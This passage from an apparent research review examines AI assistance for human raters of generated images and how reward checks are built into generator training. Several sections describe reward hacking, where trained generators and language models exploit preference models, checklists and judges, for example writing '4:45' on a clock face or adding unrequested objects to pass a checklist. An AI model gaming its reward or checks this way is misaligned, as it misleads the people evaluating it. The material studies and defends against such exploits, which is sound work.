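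Experts also agree more readily on whether a criticism is correct than on whether it matters. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), two scientists assessed each of 908 human- and AI-written comments on research papers. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%, though part of that gap may arise because the significance question had three possible answers instead of two. Similarly, a rater may accept that a background figure has six fingers and still prefer the picture.

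### False alarms, trust and time

An assistant that catches fewer faults can lead to better votes if it also raises fewer false alarms. In the earlier example of an attractive picture with a malformed hand, the clean picture got only 44% of votes. Suppose an assistant checks both pictures. If it flags only one, raters choose the other. Otherwise, they vote as before.

At its *SalArt-VQA* error rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag the faulty picture and not the clean one half the time, and the clean picture's share would rise to 72%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which missed more faults but raised far fewer false alarms, that share would rise to 87%.

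Real raters won't follow warnings so consistently. In the second study by Josephs and colleagues, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to change it, and confidence predicted this better than accuracy did. So an assistant may have the least influence on people who are confidently wrong. The opposite problem is over-reliance, accepting suggestions without checking them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. By that reasoning, an enlarged crop of the hand should help more than a paragraph asserting that the anatomy is wrong.

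Machine help can also be least effective on the hardest tasks, where raters need it most. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025), people answered questions about banks' public disclosures. An interactive AI tool raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 90.0% on simple questions, but only from 34.5% to 40.7% on the most complex ones.

Assistance saves time when the job is to mark faults in detail. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), five annotators took one day to correct a model's draft annotations of 150 generated videos and two days to annotate from scratch. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) gave 18 annotators videos with draft segments already marked, and most finished faster, with a median time saving of 35%. Their labels also became more alike. The study attributes this to clearer boundaries between segments, but in general,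 agreement can also rise because annotators have all accepted the same mistake.

A preference vote takes only a few seconds, and checking a warning would add to that. If a vote took fifteen seconds instead of five, the same budget would buy a third as many votes. That might still be worthwhile, because in the experiment by Ban and colleagues, going from about 500,000 votes to 5.6 million raised the trained generator's win rate by only three points. Losing two-thirds of the votes might therefore lower the win rate by one or two points.

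### Errors that people and machines share

Two equally accurate assistants can differ greatly in how much they help. Suppose a rater notices 30 of 100 faults, an assistant finds 60, and the rater accepts every correct warning.

| Faults the assistant finds | Found together |
|---|---|
| All 30 that the rater notices, and 30 others | 60 |
| 60 at random | 72 |
| 60 of the 70 that the rater misses | 90 |

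An assistant trained on human votes is likely to fall near the top of this table. If voters overlook loose handles when the light is attractive, the assistant learns to score such pictures highly, and its high scores may then make the next rater more confident in the same mistake. Fault localisers trained on people's marks have a similar problem. The network that Fosco and colleagues used to decide what to exaggerate learned from areas that people had painted as looking fake. *GeneVA* focuses on noticeable faults, which suits a study of what bothers viewers but not the training of an assistant that should detect faults that viewers miss.

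Ordinary accuracy tests can hide this bias. Suppose votes match careful inspection on 90 of 100 pairs. An assistant whose answers always match the votes is 90% accurate but corrects nothing. One that is 85% accurate, with errors unrelated to the voters', would on average correctly flag 8.5 of the 10 bad votes but also wrongly flag 13.5 of the 90 good ones. Raters who always followed it would make 15 errors instead of 10, so it helps only if they can check whether its flags are right.

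Raters can't easily check a machine's warning when it is based on something they can't see. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to click on signs of AI generation in 52 fake pictures and explain their choices. The researchers grouped the clicks by the reason given, such as bad lighting or nonsense text, and compared them with the regions that had influenced several AI-image detectors, as highlighted by 16 methods. The best match for any one reason had a similarity of only 0.43, where 1 means identical. The overlap was greater for some kinds of picture, including those without people. Detectors may therefore pick up things people miss, but a rater who sees nothing wrong in a highlighted patch can't tell whether the warning is right.

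Cherep and colleagues tested how far people's choices between pictures overlap with those of vision-language models. In the first of their human experiments, 64 people compared the original pictures with versions optimised for a model's choices, and with simple edits made by asking once for a more appealing picture. People chose the originals about 30% of the time when they appeared, the simple edits 56% to 62% and the optimised versions 62% to 68%, depending on the optimisation method.

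People and models agreed much less about which optimisation method was best. In a second experiment, 50 people compared the final pictures from three methods and chose each method's pictures about half the time. All nine models tested chose one method's pictures only 13% to 31% of the time, while people chose them 51% of the time. So a model may favour warm light and tidy staging, as people do, without matching their finer preferences. An assistant based on such a model would be unlikely to warn raters that staging had swayed them.

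The staging may not have misled anyone. Some edited houses gained patios or pools, and some products were shown open so that buyers could see inside. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that changes like these can be rational reasons to prefer a picture.

They also tested a remedy that doesn't depend on raters following a warning. An image editor made three passes over each pair to even out visual differences irrelevant to the choice, and 40 other people then compared the edited images.

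| Pictures | Optimised version chosen before evening out | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 72% | 57% |
| Houses | 76% | 57% |
| Job candidates | 83% | 58% |
| Products | 66% | 50% |

The editing greatly reduced the advantage, but partly by giving the original some of the optimised picture's features. This would be a serious drawback when rating a generator, because people would no longer be judging the pictures it made.

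### Which exploits an assistant could catch

A machine assistant needs a standard that doesn't come from people's votes, and much better standards are available for some exploits than for others. Direct experiments are lacking, so the last column is a judgment about what raters would probably do.

| Exploit | Independent standard | Would the vote change once the rater knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | The prompt | Often, if the user needed the object |
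| Malformed detail | Anatomy, or how an object works | Usually, if the rater can see the fault |
| Physics error | Measurements across frames | Probably, with replay |
| Sameness across outputs | Differences among many outputs | Rarely, for a single pair |
| Gloss | The requested style or a reference picture | Often not |
| Subtle perturbation | A copy without the faint pattern | Unclear |

Missing objects are the easiest case. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to label generated images, including whether a particular object appeared. Its labels matched people's nearly as well as two people's labels matched each other, even for prompts not used in its development. The prompt is a weaker standard when raters need special knowledge to judge an object. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two annotators applied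 the same written criteria, but only one had worked with the communities concerned. Their agreement varied widely between objects and was particularly low for guide canes.

Training labels for malformed details must not depend on someone noticing the fault. Researchers can create such labels by damaging intact pictures, for example by detaching a cup's handle, and recording what they changed. Most raters will probably reject an obviously malformed hand once an assistant shows them an enlarged view.

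Catching physics errors in video requires measurements that people find hard to make from memory. Software could track a croissant while an arm hides it, or compare the size of melting ice in the first and last seconds, then replay the two moments side by side. *GenVideoLens* (2026) trained seven annotators to judge 15 aspects of a video separately, because a clip can have realistic motion and still contradict how the world works. If the software also reported each aspect separately, a high average score would not hide an error such as a vanished croissant.

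Software can easily measure sameness, but telling a rater about it doesn't give them a reason to choose the other café picture. The rater would have to compare whole sets of outputs, as evaluators did in the study by Chen and colleagues.

There is no correct level of gloss. A machine assistant can measure saturation, but it can report it as a fault only if it conflicts with the prompt, for example when the user asked for a faded photograph.

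Raters can't pick out **subtle perturbations**, so instead of warning them, an assistant could show them copies of both pictures with the faintest detail removed and check whether their vote changes. Results from Cherep and colleagues suggest that altering pictures can weaken an influence on people's choices, but their edits were plainly visible, so it is unknown whether this would work for faint patterns.

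### An experiment on assisted votes

To test whether assistance helps, researchers could assemble pairs of pictures in which one has a known fault and the other is sound, with the faulty one often more attractive. They would plant some of the faults themselves. Others would come from current generators, and an expert panel would identify them under conditions like those in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. The set should also include pairs with no faults, to measure the harm from false alarms. Researchers would then randomly assign raters to four groups and have the assistant judge the same pairs alone.

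| Group | What raters receive | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A quick vote | Baseline |
| Slow | Zoom and as much time as the assisted group | Separates the machine's help from closer inspection |
| Assisted | The assistant's real warnings, including wrong ones | Measures the benefit in practice |
| Sham | The same number of warnings in random places | Measures how readily people follow any warning |

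The slow group matters because a better rating format can help without any machine. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), having annotators paint over artifacts instead of giving a score from 1 to 5 substantially improved their agreement, to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some pairs should also appear twice, unchanged, as a control. When one annotator in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) rated the same images again six months later, the agreement score between the two sets of ratings was only 0.54.

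The main outcome would be how often each group chose the sound picture. A common rule of thumb gives the number of votes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, where *p* is the average share choosing the sound picture:

votes per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

With *p* near 0.5, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference takes about 400 votes per group, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 4,400. The real numbers would be higher, because votes from the same person or on the same pair are not independent.

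To test over-reliance, the researchers could adapt the design of *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), in which one group received correct AI answers for two rounds and deceptive ones in the third. If raters followed false warnings about good pictures as readily as true warnings about faulty ones, they would be relying on the assistant instead of checking the pictures.

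After the final vote, every rater would see the expert panel's findings and could change their choice. Switching would indicate that the rater had missed something that mattered to them. Raters who kept the faulty picture would be making an informed choice, so an assistant that persuaded them to reject it would have made the data worse.

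## Building checks against exploits into training

Once a check becomes part of the reward, its accuracy on ordinary pictures no longer shows how well it will work. If a faulty picture passes the check, training makes similar pictures more likely, so the generator gradually learns to exploit the check's errors, just as it does the preference model's.

*Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a method that searches for pictures a vision-language model will score highly. When the prompt asked for an analog clock showing exactly 4:45, the search found a picture with "4:45" written on the clock face instead of the hands in the right place. Splitting the question the model was asked about each picture into several simpler ones made the score harder to exploit.

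Suppose 10 of the base model's 1,000 café pictures contain unwanted lettering, and the preference model overrates each by one point. A detector finds the nine with obvious gibberish but misses the one with a subtle misspelling. Training cancels the extra point for each picture the detector catches. Perfect training with β = 0.2 then produces this result.

| Per 1,000 pictures | Before training | After training |
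|---|---|---|
| Clean | 990 | 863 |
| Obvious gibberish | 9 | 8 |
| Subtle misspelling | 1 | 129 |
| Share of faults the detector finds | 90% | 6% |

The detector is still worth having, because without it about 600 of the 1,000 pictures would contain bad lettering. But its 90% success rate before training is a poor predictor of its success rate afterwards.

### Putting the rewards on one scale

Ban and colleagues give the most detailed method for building checks into training. Their generators became less faithful to the prompt when trained only on preferences, so they add a checklist of questions about what the prompt asks for, a second checklist for things that shouldn't be there, and detectors for known exploits. The open model Qwen3.6-27B answers all the questions during training.

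These rewards have different scales, so the researchers first normalise each one separately:

normalised score = (score − batch average) / batch standard deviation

For example, the preference scores in a batch might have a standard deviation of 2, and the checklist scores a standard deviation of 0.1. If training added the raw scores, raising the checklist score from 80% to 100% would add 0.2 points, a tenth of what one standard deviation in preference adds. After normalisation, the same improvement adds 2 points. The researchers then add the normalised scores with equal weights.

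Adding more rewards doesn't guarantee a better generator. The researchers also tried an existing recipe that combined PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, with object and lettering checks in some stages. The resulting model's pictures won only 29.0% of comparisons with the base model's, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A preference score and the first checklist did much better, at 58.9%, but the checklist gave the generator a new incentive to add objects the prompt hadn't asked for. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A solid toy is easier to recognise than one made of steam, so adding it makes the image more likely to pass a question about whether there are toys.

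### Penalising additions only when they are unwanted

The second checklist addresses this with questions such as whether the picture is free of prominent objects that aren't in the prompt. Applying these questions to every picture would penalise reasonable creative choices, so a language model first classifies each prompt as strict, neutral or open. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, a request for Seattle in the style of the illustrator Richard Scarry is neutral, and "cat in red moccasins" is open. The second checklist affects the reward only for strict prompts, which make up about 31% of the training set.

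When the researchers applied the check to all prompts, the generator sometimes removed harmless background detail and left a flat white field. Restricting the check to strict prompts raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%. The rate rose from 52.0% to 58.1% in runs that used PickScore instead of the preference model trained on Arena votes. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the gain was also clear in the PickScore runs, but there was almost none in the Arena runs.

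The sorting can be wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand as strict or not, and the model's labels matched theirs 89.5% of the time. The model missed 22 of the 122 prompts that they considered strict, so unwanted additions go unpenalised there. It also wrongly labelled 20 of the other 278 as strict, which makes the generator lose points for details the user might have welcomed.

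### Cancelling a reward instead of paying for compliance

The generator trained with both checklists still had exploits. The audit of 205 of its failures that found the garbled napkin also found a drift towards photorealism. Given a prompt for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model kept the style, but the trained generator made something closer to a photograph.

The researchers wrote one detector for gibberish lettering and another for excessive realism. The first needs only the finished picture, because gibberish is wrong whatever the base model would have produced. Excessive realism is harder to judge from one picture, so the second detector compares the trained generator's picture with the base model's, in both orders, to determine which looks more photographic. It applies only when photorealism would conflict with the prompt.

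A detector can then veto a positive preference score:

new preference score = *z* − *v* × max(*z*, 0)

Here *z* is the normalised preference score, and *v* is 1 if any applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. Four café pictures show the effect.

| Picture | Original score | Fault found | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, scribbled napkin | 1.5 | yes | 0 |
| Dull, scribbled napkin | −0.4 | yes | −0.4 |
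| Attractive, clean napkin | 0.9 | no | 0.9 |
| Dull, clean napkin | −0.7 | no | −0.7 |

The first picture loses 1.5 points, while the second stays at −0.4 because it has no positive score to cancel. The two clean pictures earn nothing for being clean, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detector's check.

The veto is fairly mild. A score of 0 is the batch average, so the attractive picture with the scribble still scores higher than the dull, clean one. The attractive picture also keeps its checklist scores. If it scored 0.8 for fidelity, its total would fall from 2.3 to 0.8, and training might still reinforce it.

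Training could instead use the detector's verdict as another reward. Suppose the detector passes 90% of pictures, and training normalises its verdicts like the other scores. Each passing picture then gains 0.33 points and each failing one loses 3. One false alarm could outweigh a large improvement in everything else, and the generator could learn to avoid lettering altogether to escape the penalty.

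This version did much worse in practice. It won 52.6% of comparisons with the base model, while the veto won 63.5%. With PickScore, the figures were 41.9% and 57.1%. GPT-5.4 also favoured the veto in both cases. With the Arena preference model, letting the detectors veto pictures for every prompt, instead of only selected ones, lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9%.

### Whether the detectors helped

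In the main results with the Arena preference model, the veto was clearly better than the added reward, but it didn't beat having no detectors.

| Training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score and first checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Both checklists, detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Both checklists, detectors as a reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |
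| Average of the second and third models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The detectors did change which comparisons the generator won. Fidelity accounted for 16% of the veto model's wins, compared with 9% for the model without detectors, and clean lettering accounted for 9%, compared with 3%. The model without detectors won more often on composition and style. Compared with the base model, the model without detectors clearly lost on 204 prompts and the veto model clearly lost on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same.

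Ban and colleagues therefore combined the model trained without detectors with the veto model. Both consisted of the same frozen base model plus a small set of learned adjustments, so the researchers could average the two sets of adjustments without further training. The averaged model won 56.0% of comparisons on prompts that only the model without detectors had lost, and 39.7% on prompts that only the veto model had lost. Some of this recovery would probably have happened anyway, because a model may have lost on a prompt only because it happened to generate a poor picture.

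Averaging raised the overall result from 64.2% to 66.0%, a gain small enough to be chance. But the averaged model also did better in the PickScore runs, at 62.6% against 58.1% and 57.1% for the two models it came from. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, it won 60.1%, while both original models won 56.3%. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run helped less, so combining models trained with different rewards seems to matter.

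Live votes provide better evidence that people liked the result. On Arena's leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev scored 1132.8, the model trained with both checklists scored 1190.3, and the averaged model scored 1202.1. The averaged model's win rate over FLUX.2-dev is about 60%, or between roughly 57% and 62% given the margins of error. Its 11.8-point lead over the model trained with both checklists is within its own 13-point margin of error. Even if that lead is real, it amounts to winning about 52% of votes.

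The researchers didn't put the veto model on the leaderboard by itself, so the votes support the whole recipe but not the detectors specifically. Ideogram 4's score also rose without detectors, from 1204 to 1223.5, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes against its earlier version. The researchers didn't use detectors for it because they saw no clear exploits in its pictures after training with the checklists.

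### A detector made from 200 pictures

The two detectors in this recipe detect specific habits. Hong and colleagues built a more general one, ArtifactReward, to address the broken objects that appeared under every reward they tested. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, and needs only about 200 example pictures, some clean and some with artifacts.

The researchers didn't retrain the model. They started with a simple question about unrealistic artifacts, found pictures that it led the model to misjudge, and had a language model diagnose the mistakes and rewrite the question. They kept the versions that worked best and repeated the process. One final version mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects. The score depends on how strongly the model favours "no" over "yes":

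score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

On the 202 pairs used to test the other scorers, ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161, the faulty one higher in 39 and both the same in 2. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for the best of the others. The figure may be optimistic, because the paper doesn't mention keeping the test pairs separate from the 200 examples.

The researchers then added ArtifactReward to the rewards for Janus-Pro. GPT-4o graded the pictures.

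| Generator and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Smaller model, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Larger model, before training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Larger model, HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Larger model, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Adding ArtifactReward more than reversed the larger model's loss of realism under HPS training. The model is unlikely to have avoided broken objects mainly by drawing fewer objects, because consistency with the prompt didn't fall. Aesthetics fell in both cases, perhaps because the pictures became less saturated. When the smaller model's other reward was the object detector Grounding DINO, adding ArtifactReward improved both aesthetics and realism.

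ArtifactReward rewards the generator for passing a check, an approach that failed in the experiment by Ban and colleagues. The outcomes may have differed because ArtifactReward gives a graded score, so a doubtful picture gets a slightly lower reward instead of failing outright. The generators and faults were also different, and neither team tested the other's approach. GPT-4o's grades don't show whether people preferred the more realistic pictures.

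*WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a newer generator that combines several of these ideas. Its training normalises four rewards separately, for fit to the prompt, aesthetics, lettering and natural appearance. The aesthetic reward includes a detector for deformed structures. Any visible text lowers the reward if the prompt rules out lettering, but otherwise only faulty text does.

For image editing, the same system multiplies scores so that a good-looking result can't make up for ignoring the instruction:

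reward = prompt following × (0.4 + 0.4 × consistency + 0.2 × visual quality)

An edit that scores 0.5 for following the instruction gets at most 0.5 overall, however good it looks. One that follows the instruction fully, with 0.7 for consistency and 0.6 for quality, gets 0.8. This cap prevents an attractive picture from making up for a poorly followed instruction, even when no detector has flagged it, but only if the instruction-following score is accurate.

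### Checks that change during training

A fixed checklist can fail under long training even if every question on it is sensible. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rubric Dropout* with language models that answer medical and science questions. During training, one judge model graded each answer against a checklist, and a stronger judge occasionally graded the answers too. In the main medical run, both judges' grades rose at first. The stronger judge's grade peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's grade rose to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges wouldn't explain why one grade fell while the other rose.

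Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the questions at each step, so that no shortcut works every time. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same questions, which keeps the comparison fair. On the science questions, dropping about half raised the stronger judge's average late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The average still declined during training, but more slowly.

Random omission works less well when questions overlap. If three questions all reward the same shortcut and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are omitted only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar questions and dropping each group as a unit. Grouping would suit image checklists, in which several questions often depend on the same object, but the experiments covered only text.

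Leaving questions out can't reveal an exploit that none of the questions covers. *CARE* (2026), also about language models, distinguishes questions with loopholes from checklists that miss new exploits, and argues for updating the questions as exploits appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such updates respond only to behaviour the model has already produced, so it simulates exploits before training begins and repairs the checklist to detect them.

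In image generation, some teams update the reward model itself. Mao and colleagues collect reference pictures and compare their average score with the average for the generator's pictures. If the generator's average is higher, they treat this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the reward model to prefer the references. With PickScore, this method reached almost the same score as ordinary training (22.78 against 22.82), but expert evaluators preferred its pictures for quality 70% of the time. Some of PickScore's bias remained, and training still tended to lower image quality relative to the base model.

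*SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators, also updates its reward model during training. But Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRe* that updating alone can fail. They trained the video generator Wan2.1 with a reward model that scores a video in compressed form, before the generator has finished removing the noise. They tracked the share of finished videos with substantial movement, which was 68% before training.

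| Reward model | What happened to movement |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Fell to 28% by step 1,000 in one run |
| Updated, without the anchors | Rose to between 84% and 90%, then fell to between 17% and 19% |
| Updated, with the anchors | 87% at step 600 |

Real videos serve as anchors for both the reward model and the generator. The reward model is trained to score good real videos above both generated ones and poor real ones, so it can't succeed just by detecting what looks artificial. Once a generated video scores as high as a matching real one, a higher score earns the generator no more reward, and a separate term keeps its videos similar to real ones. Without these limits, the generator drifted towards nearly still videos, and its consistency scores rose as the movement disappeared.

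Even with the anchors, image quality fell from 67.9 before training to 64.4 after. All these measurements are automatic, so they don't show whether viewers preferred the result.

The choice of references also determines which faults an updated reward model can learn to reject. Mao and colleagues used reference pictures from another generator, Qwen-Image. If Qwen-Image often produces cups with loose handles, the reward model will learn from examples that include this fault. Photographs of real cups would avoid that problem, but they would be poor references for a storybook illustration.

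### Blind spots that several checks share

Using several checks helps most when they make different mistakes. In the recipe by Ban and colleagues, the Arena preference model and the model that answers the questions both start from Qwen3.6-27B. If Qwen3.6-27B can't detect a small gap between a cup and its handle, the preference score, both checklists and any new detector for handles may all miss it. In the PickScore runs, the preference model doesn't overlap with the checks in this way, but the checks still all use the same judge.

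Switching to a model from another family may not fully solve the problem. Bhatnagar used a vision-language model to pick the best of several pictures, then asked other models to judge the picks. Judges built on Qwen and Llama both passed too many of the wrong pictures, though the Llama judge's error was smaller and was clear in only one of two sets of human checks. A second family can therefore reduce shared mistakes, but agreement between two models is still weaker evidence than it seems.

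An audit has a similar limit, because someone has to recognise a picture as a failure before it can be among the 205 inspected. Garbled lettering and a missing illustration style are easy to notice when pictures are side by side, but an attractive café scene with a loose handle might win its comparison and never reach the auditors.

A higher Arena score can't rule out a rater exploit, because the preference model was trained on votes that similar visitors cast under much the same conditions. To rule one out, experts would have to inspect a random sample of pictures from before and after training, including the ones that won, and count the faults without knowing which generator made each picture.
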